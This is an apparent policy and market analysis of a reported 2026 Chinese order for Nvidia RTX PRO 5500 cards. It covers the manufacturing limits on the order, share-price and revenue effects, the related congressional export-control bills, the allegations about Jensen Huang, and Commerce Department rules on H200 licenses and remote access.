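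TSMC makes chips on discs of silicon, called wafers, that are 300 millimeters across. About 70 chips the size of the one in the RTX PRO 5500 fit on a wafer, so 3 million cards would need at least 43,000 wafers. Defects would raise that number, although Nvidia can use some imperfect chips because the card does not need all of the chip's cores. The RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same chip, has about 2,300 more cores than the 5500.

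But TSMC makes Rubin's processors with a 3-nanometer process and the Blackwell chip in the RTX PRO 5500 with an older one from its 5-nanometer family, so their wafers are not interchangeable. Moving Nvidia's largest customers to Rubin could even free some of the older production lines, unless TSMC converts them to newer processes or Nvidia fills them with other products.

Nvidia has other products that could use the manufacturing capacity needed for the RTX PRO 5500. TSMC makes the B300 and H200 on the same older family of processes, and demand for such chips was still rising in November. 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a report on Nvidia's earnings call from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, states that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since launch. It also states that customers who rented Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were renewing multi-year contracts at up to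 twice the original price. The RTX PRO 5500 may therefore compete for capacity more directly with Nvidia's older data-center chips than with Rubin.

Silicon might not be the main limit either. Data-center chips need advanced packaging, a difficult process that joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory. The RTX PRO 5500 avoids that step by using ordinary memory modules on the circuit board, but each card has 28 of them, so 3 million cards would need 84 million. Memory makers divide their factories between these modules and the stacked memory for chips like Rubin, so the two products also compete for memory production. None of Reuters' sources identified which component is in shortest supply.

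Nvidia is buying more capacity. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer, an increase about three times the value of the $35 billion Chinese order. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reproduces the company's press release, lists plans to expand manufacturing with partners including Amkor, which packages and tests chips, and Ibiden, which makes the bases they sit on. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the company's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Kerravala notes that TSMC's leadership was at Nvidia's offices the week of the results.

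These commitments show that Nvidia could afford to make many more cards, but not how much of the new capacity will be ready in 2027 or whether Nvidia will use any of it for a workstation card for China. Chinese buyers may also be unable to get cards sooner by paying more. Management told investors that customers pay uniform prices and that it gives priority to those with their sites and financing ready, according to 东方财富网. Those remarks were about data-center customers, and Nvidia may treat card buyers differently.

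### What share prices can and cannot show

The clearest market reaction came three weeks before anyone reported the October order. The Information published its story about Beijing's possible approval on Sunday, September 27. When trading resumed on Monday, four Chinese chip companies fell sharply:

| Company | What it does | Fall on September 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Designs graphics processors | 6.3% |
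| Cambricon | Designs AI chips | 5.7% |
| Hua Hong | Manufactures chips for other companies | Nearly 5% |
| SMIC | China's largest contract chip manufacturer | 3.7% |

These falls make sense if investors thought imports of Nvidia cards would take sales from domestic suppliers. Moore Threads, whose products are most like Nvidia's, fell the most, followed by Cambricon. SMIC would suffer indirectly, because Chinese chip designers that lost customers would order less from its factories.

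Hua Hong fits this explanation less well. It mainly makes older types of chips for products such as cars and appliances, and those chips can't run a language model. Yet its shares fell further than SMIC's. That looks more like investors selling Chinese chip stocks as a group than carefully judging who would lose business to the RTX PRO 5500. If so, the four falls are not independent pieces of evidence.

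To isolate the effect of a news story, economists usually subtract the price movement they would have expected without it. If, hypothetically, the Chinese market had fallen 2% on September 28 and Cambricon normally moved one and a half times as much as the market, the market's fall would account for three percentage points of Cambricon's 5.7% drop. Chip stocks also often rise or fall by several percent in a day for no obvious reason. The September falls are reasonable evidence that investors saw Nvidia's return as bad for its Chinese rivals, but they cannot show how bad.

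The coverage of the order does not establish how shares in Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent or the Chinese chipmakers moved in response on October 20 and 21. ByteDance has no listed shares. Stan's summary of the Reuters story was online by about 9:30 a.m. in New York, when the US market opens and hours after the Chinese markets had closed. A proper comparison would therefore use Nvidia's price on October 20 and Chinese companies' prices in Hong Kong and Shanghai on October 21.

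Such a comparison would still be weak evidence, partly because investors had learned from a leak three weeks before October 20 that Beijing might allow purchases and that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted the card. Those who believed it had already bought or sold accordingly. On October 20, investors learned only how large the orders were and how few of them Nvidia expected to fill.

Strong demand is good for Nvidia, but a shortage limits what it can earn from it. The 3 million orders for a foreign rival's product are bad news for a company like Cambricon, but most of the buyers will go without and may turn to domestic chips. Alibaba and Tencent would spend a great deal of money to gain computing power, though they would probably spend less and gain less than they had planned. A flat share price could mean that investors ignored the report or that they thought the good and bad parts canceled out.

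A $3.5 billion sale would also be small for Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in the quarter, or $2.70 a share, and so has about 24 billion shares. At Nvidia's average gross margin of about 75% (the share of revenue left after production costs) and a 17% tax rate, the middle of its forecast range, the sale would add about $2.2 billion to profit, or 9 cents a share. Even the whole $35 billion would add only about 90 cents. Nvidia's share price routinely moves by more than 9 cents, so nobody could separate the effect of that profit from the effect of the day's other news. A visible jump would have to reflect something larger, such as a belief that China was reopening to Nvidia permanently.

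Nvidia's shares moved much more in November. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), from a news digest, reports that they fell about 13% after the company published its results on November 17. This fall should not be counted as a response to the Chinese order, which had been public for four weeks, because investors were reacting to many things at once. Huang had resigned five days before the results, and the board said that day that it did not intend to reinstate him, though it reinstated him on November 23. The US Securities and Exchange Commission was also investigating the company's accounting, and Nvidia had forecast lower profit margins.

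### Would the sales be new revenue?

There is no published analyst's estimate, so the best guide to how Wall Street might have treated the order is the RTX 6000D in 2025. The 1.5 million cards in JPMorgan's forecast would have been worth $10.5 billion at roughly $7,000 each, but weak demand and Beijing's intervention upset that forecast within weeks of the first shipments. An analyst who remembers that would hesitate to add even a much larger order to a forecast before the cards had shipped.

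Some of the revenue would probably still be new. Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's stronger chips, so a card sold to them doesn't usually replace a more expensive sale. Nvidia has also lost nearly all of its Chinese data-center business, so the card would displace little existing revenue there. And if the older production lines have spare capacity once customers move to Rubin, Nvidia could make the cards without giving up many other sales.

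The argument that the order adds little to Nvidia's earnings depends on the shortage. A company that can already sell everything it makes doesn't earn more just by gaining another customer. If Nvidia can make only a limited number of RTX PRO 5500s, each card it sells to China is one it can't sell elsewhere. The November listing at $17,999 suggests that other buyers may pay more than $11,400, though part of the difference could be a reseller's margin. Critics in Washington make a related argument that sales to China take supply from American customers. For investors, however, the order's value depends only on whether Nvidia earns more from it than from the best alternative use of the same chips and memory.

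Chinese companies that install RTX PRO 5500s at home may also rent fewer Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. But computing power is so scarce that the operators of those data centers could probably find other customers.

If Nvidia sends 300,000 cards to China, it will record $3.4 billion in revenue. If it could have sold half of them elsewhere at the same price, only $1.7 billion of that is new. If it could have sold all of them elsewhere at that price, the Chinese order adds nothing to total revenue, although it would still give Nvidia more customers to fall back on if demand weakened.

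Keeping those customers may be worth more to Nvidia than the first year's sales. Kerravala, a technology analyst, argues that the company's advantage has always been the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, rather than the chips themselves. He doesn't apply this to China, but it fairly clearly matters there. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips are likely to buy more of them, and Chinese developers who switch to Huawei's may not come back. Even a few hundred thousand cards could help keep some of them from switching. That benefit is very hard to value in dollars, and it would be worth little if Beijing again told companies to stop buying Nvidia's products.

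The order is less risky for Nvidia than its earlier sales of the H20. Nvidia made the H20 specifically for China, which is why the license requirement of April 2025 threatened to cost it so much. It sells the RTX PRO 5500 in other countries too, so if either government blocked shipments, Nvidia could offer the cards to other customers, though it might have to cut the price to sell so many quickly.

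### What Nvidia said in November

Nvidia's results did not make clear how much it expects from the order. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, and said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China", according to TechPowerUp. That statement may not cover the RTX PRO 5500, so it does not necessarily mean that Nvidia expects to sell nothing to the three companies.

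Nvidia divides its revenue into Data Center, which brought in $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, and Edge Computing, which brought in $8.2 billion. It has not said publicly which will include this card. The card is a workstation product, so it seems to belong in Edge Computing, and in that case Nvidia could have included some Chinese sales in its forecast without contradicting itself. If Nvidia counts the card as data-center revenue because cloud providers are buying it for inference, the forecast excludes its Chinese sales.

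The choice could be awkward for Nvidia. The card is much more likely to stay within US export rules if BIS accepts that Nvidia designs and markets it for workstations. An accounting category would not decide that question, but reporting billions of dollars from the card as data-center revenue would give critics an obvious argument that it is a data-center product. In Edge Computing, the sales would be hard to miss. At The Information's rate of 500,000 cards a quarter, China alone would add $5.7 billion a quarter, or about 70% of that business's current revenue. Investors may therefore be able to see from Nvidia's 2027 results whether large deliveries have begun, even if the company never gives a figure for the card.

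The forecast would have shown little in either case, because few cards will be delivered in the period it covers. Even if all of the roughly 60,000 cards that Chinese buyers expect in the first months arrived before the end of January, they would bring in about $0.7 billion, which is less than Nvidia's 3% margin of error of $3.9 billion.

Nvidia may still expect to sell in China when it leaves the country out of a forecast. It assumed no Chinese data-center revenue for the months ahead even though ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s in August. The US or Chinese government can stop those sales at short notice, so it is prudent not to count on them.

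The longer forecast has more room to include sales of the card, but Nvidia did not connect the two. Raising expected growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75% adds at least $20 billion to that year's revenue, about what 2 million cards would bring in. On the call, Kress attributed the increase to more support from suppliers. She said the forecast accounted for how ready data centers were, how strong and lasting demand was, and whether customers could raise the money, according to 东方财富网. The site's list of main points from the call mentions neither the RTX PRO 5500 nor sales to China. It does include a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls, which the chair, Harvey Jones, announced alongside the search for Huang's successor.

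## What members of Congress said and proposed

No member of Congress appears to have commented publicly on the Chinese order in the nearly three weeks between Reuters' report and the scandal over Jensen Huang. From November 10, lawmakers of both parties called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but they were responding to the allegations about Huang, and the bills they wanted to pass predated both stories.

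By December 4, three of those bills were close to becoming part of the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Press descriptions suggest the bills would keep Nvidia's strongest chips out of China for at least 18 months but would probably let Nvidia sell the RTX PRO 5500 there.

### Congress before the order

The main bill on chip sales, the AI OVERWATCH Act, began as a response to a different Nvidia product, the H200. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 as the Trump administration moved to approve H200 licenses. The bill would give Congress the kind of oversight of chip exports that it has over arms sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Republicans and Democrats on the committee approved it on January 21, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip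 Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) described the approval as likely to open a rift with the administration.

In March the same committee voted 42-0 for a bill on tracking advanced chips. It resembles the Chip Security Act, which Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors in the Senate. A third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines. By mid-July lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the NDAA. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry. A week later Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information about what she called the administration's failure to enforce AI chip controls. Her office announced the demand in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (Senate Banking Committee,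 2026).

Senate Democrats stepped up their criticism of Trump's export policy in September, when Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer of New York held a news conference on September 23 with Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey. Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls and said the president "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software from China. Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law and said Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during the visit. Four days later, The Information reported that Beijing might let Chinese companies buy the RTX PRO 5500.

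The Democrats were asking for votes on measures that many Republicans already supported. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Republicans had agreed to include the bills in a manager's amendment, a large package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble before the full chamber votes. The defense bill could not advance until after the November elections. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one.

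Most of the organized opposition came from industry. On September 3, a group of trade associations led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to urge congressional leaders to leave Cotton's bill out of the NDAA. The associations argued that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology would make foreign buyers distrust it. The AI company Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying against the bills, according to an Axios report that Roll Call cited.

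When Reuters reported the order on October 20, Congress had already drafted a response to Chinese chip purchases, but nobody had written it with a card like the RTX PRO 5500 in mind.

### Silence on the order

No statement about the order from John Moolenaar, Raja Krishnamoorthi or Warren seems to have reached the national press before November 8, though all three are among the lawmakers who follow the subject most closely. Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House select committee on China, and Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, sits on it. Warren had attacked Nvidia's Chinese sales for months. A remark in a local interview or on social media could easily have been missed.

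The November 3 election is the most likely explanation. The story broke two weeks earlier, when most members were campaigning at home and the defense bill was on hold. The card also reportedly complied with the rules, so a critic would have had to explain why the rules were wrong, which is harder than accusing a company of breaking them. These are guesses about motives, and lawmakers or their staff may have discussed the order in private.

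In the first week of November, Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford of Arkansas, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee, asked Nvidia's Huang for a closed-door briefing on a separate matter. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that they wanted to hear about his relationship with a businesswoman named Alice Huang.

### The allegations about Huang

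Alice Huang was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for the Chinese government and Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Beijing has denied that she is a spy. Jensen Huang admitted on November 8 to an affair but disputes that she was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe the relationship had compromised national security or company secrets.

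Trump said on November 9 that the FBI was looking into the matter and that he supported Huang. Over the next week, members of Congress responded by demanding investigations and renewing their calls for the export bills.

On November 10, Schumer called on Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts and demanded a full accounting of Trump's defense of Huang. Moolenaar said the same day that the defense bill should include restrictions on chip exports, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026). Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said Nvidia had been asking permission to sell advanced chips to China, and wanted to know how far a Chinese spy had influenced Huang's decisions. Gallego's point about permission fits the H200, which needs a license, but not the RTX PRO 5500 if, as reported, Nvidia can ship that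 card without permission.

Huang resigned on November 12. That day, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, told reporters that he favored limiting chip exports to China and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" on it. He said limits made sense especially in light of "recent developments", which "might change a few minds around here" (Morgan 2026, *Speaker Johnson says Congress developing consensus on limiting chip exports to China*). Johnson didn't say which developments he meant, but the scandal was that day's news and the order was three weeks old.

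The inquiries continued after the resignation. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported that John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate Republican leader, supported a Senate investigation into Huang's possible influence on AI and chip policy. Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing. Late that evening, Moolenaar, Mast and Crawford asked Huang for a closed-door interview on December 1. Moolenaar had already warned that the committees would subpoena Huang if he did not agree to a date.

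Moolenaar also said that Huang had been among the strongest opponents of export controls, and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion".

The scandal made it harder for Huang to present Congress with his arguments against the controls, though whom he was seeing had no bearing on whether those arguments were right.

Krishnamoorthi wanted Congress to act before it finished its work in December. On November 15, EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026) reported his complaint that legislation he had steered through the House was still waiting in the Senate. He asked Huang about secrets, the possible diversion of advanced chips and Chinese access to them through Megaspeed's data centers. The next day, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, and Moolenaar welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce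 Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China, which does not rule out selling it a slower card.

### Huang's return and the December 3 hearing

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks after he resigned. The board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

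Ten days later Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, had called him to appear while he was out of the job. PBS News reported that Huang apologized for falling short of company standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), but lawmakers signaled that they would keep investigating.

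The smuggling question has little to do with the October order. Smugglers profit from chips that customers in China can't buy legally, but the card that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered is reportedly legal for them to buy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) doesn't mention any question about the RTX PRO 5500 in its account of the hearing.

Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attacked the fees the government had sought on chip exports to China as unconstitutional (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). Political Wire ran *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) alongside a headline that Cotton would push an investigation of Nvidia even if it implicated Trump.

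### What the order and the affair each changed

There is no public sign that the order changed any bill. The most likely evidence of a change would be new language on workstation cards, a lower performance threshold or a cap on the number of chips a Chinese company can buy. Press accounts of the December package describe none of these.

The affair clearly prompted the letters to Huang and the demands for briefings, but its effect on the legislation is less certain. The three bills in the December package have the same names as bills lawmakers were promoting in the summer, and the defense bill would have come up after the elections anyway. Republicans also had reason to settle the matter quickly because they would lose control of Congress in January.

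Still, the scandal probably improved the bills' chances. Johnson said it might change minds, and Scott first signaled his support for the measures on December 3, according to the Politico report that Political Wire quoted. He did so shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. A year earlier, industry lobbying helped remove a chip measure from the defense bill at a similar stage, but in December 2026 Nvidia was in a much weaker position to try again.

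### How the proposals would work

As of December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts into the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and Bloomberg expected the text to be released within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the final bill, and Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills try hard to attach them to it.

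In November, the proposed manager's amendment to S 4784, the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 bill, contained two main kinds of chip provision, according to Mollenkamp. One would require security mechanisms that help verify whether someone had diverted chips to countries of concern. The other would ban exports of "certain very powerful chips" to those countries. The two chambers negotiate the final package, so its wording may differ from the amendment's.

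**The AI OVERWATCH Act**, championed in the Senate by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would combine a temporary ban with a lasting review. It would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-caliber chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version that Mast's committee approved in January set the ban at two years or more, so negotiators seem to have shortened it.

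For other advanced chips, Congress would get 30 days to block a license. The model is the law on arms sales, which requires the president to notify Congress of a large sale and lets members pass a joint resolution to stop it. The president can veto that resolution, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. If the chip review follows the same procedure, opponents of a license would usually need two-thirds of both chambers. The review's main effect might then be to force the administration to disclose and defend each sale.

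**The Chip Security Act** deals with chips after they leave the United States. Cotton's version would require advanced chips to have location tracking and exporters to tell the government if they learned of diversion or tampering. The December version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, Faisal writes. Nvidia had already said on November 30 that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

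**Limits on remote access** started as a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department tools to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. By December the AI OVERWATCH Act included language on the same problem, backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were already trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions.

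**The MATCH Act** would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If allied governments did not align their rules with Washington's within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The Dutch government objected on ASML's behalf. Negotiators later replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission.

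**The GAIN AI Act** is the only major proposal outside the December package. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China. Banks sponsored it in 2025, and Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully to remove it from that year's defense bill. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, and asked whether he now supported it. Faisal reports that Huang did not recall the comment at issue.

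### Would any of them cover the RTX PRO 5500?

The answers below rest on press descriptions of the bills. The exact definitions in the final text could change several of them.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Status on December 4, 2026 | Would it cover the RTX PRO 5500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, 18-month ban | Sales of Blackwell-caliber chips to China | In the agreed defense package | Probably not, unless the ban covers every chip with the Blackwell design |
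| AI OVERWATCH Act, 30-day review | Licenses for other advanced chips; the 2025 draft covered chips at or above the H20's capabilities | In the agreed defense package | Possibly, depending on how the bill measures capability and whether the card needs a license |
| Remote access limits | Chinese use of advanced chips in data centers abroad | Included in the AI OVERWATCH Act | No, because the buyers would import the cards |
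| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips shipped abroad without tracking or monitoring | In the agreed defense package | Unclear; it would impose monitoring and would not ban the sale |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment | In the agreed defense package | No |
| GAIN AI Act | Sales of advanced chips to China before US customers have had a chance to buy | Outside the package | Unclear, but potentially severe for this order |

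The word "Blackwell" could mislead anyone following the order, because it covers both the RTX PRO 5500 and Nvidia's cheapest current gaming cards. A literal ban on the design would stop the order and exports of those gaming cards. It would also give Nvidia a reason to sell a similar chip under a new name.

A performance-based ban is more likely. Mollenkamp's phrase "certain very powerful chips" suggests this, and Bloomberg Law described the January version as writing existing export controls into law. A card under the current limit on total processing performance (TPP) has less than a tenth of the B300's TPP.

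If the ban covered the card, it would block nearly the whole order. An eighteen-month ban starting in late December 2026 would last until about June 2028, and Nvidia's commercial deliveries are due to begin in early 2027.

Whether the 30-day review would cover the RTX PRO 5500 is the hardest part to judge. Mast's original draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. The card probably computes faster than the H20, but its memory and links to other chips are much slower. A bill that counted only computing speed would therefore probably cover the card, while one that required a chip to match the H20 on every measure would exempt it.

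Faisal describes the review as a chance to block licenses, but the card reportedly needs none. Congress would therefore have nothing to review unless the act also required a license for every chip above its own threshold. If the card turned out to exceed the present limit on computing speed, Nvidia would generally need a license, and the sale could come before Congress.

The GAIN AI Act would have been a much greater obstacle to the order if its definition of an advanced chip had included the card. The card was already so scarce that American companies that wanted it could have bought first, leaving Chinese buyers with whatever remained.

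None of the main proposals, as reported, limits how many chips below the threshold a Chinese company can buy, though the October order was remarkable because of the number of cards. Three million cards with a TPP of 4,750 each would have the same total computing speed as about 900,000 H200s, although their slow links would make them far less useful for training. Warren's summary of the three bills at the time of the hearing began with "Don't send chips to China". A law that did that would stop the order, but the bills she was supporting are narrower.

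Two of them could make the card more attractive. Chinese companies that lost access to rented chips abroad would need more computing power at home, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment would make it harder for Huawei and other domestic suppliers to provide it. If the RTX PRO 5500 stayed legal, it would be one of the few ways left to get that computing power.

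## What the Commerce Department and the White House said and did

Nobody at the Commerce Department or the White House appears to have commented publicly on the October order or the RTX PRO 5500. That includes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. By early December the administration had not changed the card's export status, so Nvidia could apparently still ship it to China without a license.

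Officials were dealing with other chips. They defended the program for selling H200s to China, restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers and acted against companies they suspected of diverting chips. Much of this happened in the two weeks after the allegations about Jensen Huang, but the H200 program dates from January, and officials had worried about Chinese access to chips abroad since at least June.

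### The nearest thing to a comment

On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed". Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, took Bessent to mean that Washington did not need to restrict sales of older Nvidia chips any further.

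Nvidia had unveiled the RTX PRO 5500, which uses the Blackwell design, two months earlier, so it is not an older chip. But Bessent's remark, taken literally, covers all the restrictions, including the thresholds that the card reportedly meets. If an order for 3 million legal cards had alarmed him, he probably would not have called those restrictions proper. He may not have been thinking about the card, though, and the Treasury does not set the thresholds.

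No official has explained the silence elsewhere, but two reasons are plausible. When a company applies for a license, officials have to make a decision and may have to defend it later, but if a card needs no license, they have nothing to announce. Commenting could also have caused the administration trouble, because approving of the order would have given critics in Congress a target, and objecting to it would have annoyed Beijing a month after Xi Jinping's state visit.

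### The H200 program

Chinese companies can also legally get Nvidia's H200, but with far more conditions. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Under a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, BIS would judge applications for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026).

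To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things:

- **Supply.** The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of the product sent to China will be no more than half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
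- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance in the United States before export. It can test a sample from each batch.
- **Users.** The chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer will screen its customers. The exporter must also list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.
- **Models.** A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

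Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January that the ban on military use "would be very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". The volume and testing conditions are easier to check because the evidence is in the United States.

None of these conditions applies to a card that needs no license:

| | H200 | RTX PRO 5500, if it is below the thresholds |
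|---|---|---|
| BIS license | Required for each sale or group of sales | Not required |
| Limit on quantity | Half of US shipments, by computing power | None |
| Priority for American customers | Exporter must certify it | None |
| Independent testing | In the United States, before export | None |
| List of remote users | Required | None |
| Payment to the US government | 25% | None reported |

If BIS decided that the RTX PRO 5500 needed a license, the conditions on supply and volume would be the hardest to meet. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million cards in 2027. The volume limit would allow China at most 1 million of them, and only if American customers bought the other 2 million. Nvidia would also have to certify that the exports delayed no American orders, when it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

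The RTX PRO 5500 might also be too new to qualify. BIS's summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when it published the rule, eight months before Nvidia unveiled the card. The regulatory text does not repeat that condition, so it is unclear whether BIS would apply it.

### The 25% payment and Meeks's objection

The January rule does not mention the 25% payment. Instead, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, the day before the rule took effect. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s bound for China must first enter the United States for testing. Nvidia owes the tariff when they enter.

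Shilov reported that Gregory Meeks, the New York Democrat who objected to the arrangement in December, said "they were trying to do something illegal". Meeks also questioned Nvidia's donation to Trump's White House ballroom.

Article I of the Constitution says "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has read this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a federal harbor tax as it applied to exports, because exporters paid based on the value of their cargo and not the services they used. A 25% share of revenue has the same flaw. The 2018 law that gives BIS its authority also forbids it from charging a fee to consider a license application.

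The administration's best defense is that it is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows. But the H200s enter the country only because the government requires it, and they leave again after testing, so a court might well treat the charge as an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. Somebody with standing would have to sue, though, and Nvidia, the obvious candidate, has little reason to challenge an arrangement that lets it sell the chips.

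Meeks's objection doesn't directly affect the October order. Nvidia can ship RTX PRO 5500s from Asia to China without bringing them into the United States, and nobody has reported that it would owe the government anything for them. A 25% payment on the three companies' full order would have been almost $9 billion.

### How many H200s did BIS approve?

On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the first detailed figures on the program. As of May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 license applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, so BIS had approved about a quarter.

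BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, or 17% of the total, and 75,000 for Alibaba, or about 9%. It also approved 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Associated Press singled out these four because the Defense Department has identified each as having ties to the Chinese military. That probably explains why ByteDance is not on the list, even though it received H200s in August.

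The Pentagon's list of companies tied to the military mainly restricts defense contracts. It does not in itself stop Nvidia from selling Alibaba or Tencent an RTX PRO 5500, even though a separate rule excludes military users. The Pentagon can list a company without showing that a particular shipment of chips is for military use.

The approved chips come close to the October order in total computing speed, if Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500 just under the TPP threshold, and almost exactly match it in total memory bandwidth:

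| | Total TPP | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 879,868 H200s | About 13.9 billion | About 4.2 billion GB/s |
| 3 million RTX PRO 5500s | About 14.3 billion | About 4.2 billion GB/s |

The comparison treats all the approved chips as H200s, although some were AMD's slightly faster MI325Xs. It also ignores the H200's much better links between chips. For inference on models that fit on one or a few cards, the two totals are roughly comparable. BIS attached a long list of conditions to the approved chips but apparently had no say over the RTX PRO 5500 order.

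Neither total measures what reached China. An approval only lets a company sell. Nvidia described its H200 shipments as "limited", and in the week of November 16 it said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, even though it still had approvals. The October order may shrink just as much before any cards arrive.

Beijing also held the program back. According to a Reuters report cited by Nextgov, Chinese customs authorities told agents in January that the H200 was not permitted, and officials told technology companies to buy it only when absolutely necessary. An application to BIS is therefore weak evidence that a company could complete a purchase, and the 3.4 million figure may be inflated for the same reasons as the card orders.

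In response to the committee's figures, a BIS spokesperson said the department had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" about H200 licenses, including rejections. Even if that is true, it would not help Congress track the RTX PRO 5500, which needs no license.

### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips outside China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June that officials feared Chinese companies had acquired banned chips through their overseas subsidiaries, and that the administration had issued guidance to stop it. BIS already required a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But companies from other countries could still buy chips for their data centers and rent them to Chinese customers.

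BIS restricted this practice with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments. The press release is dated November 15, and BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day. The documents use "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because a Trump executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

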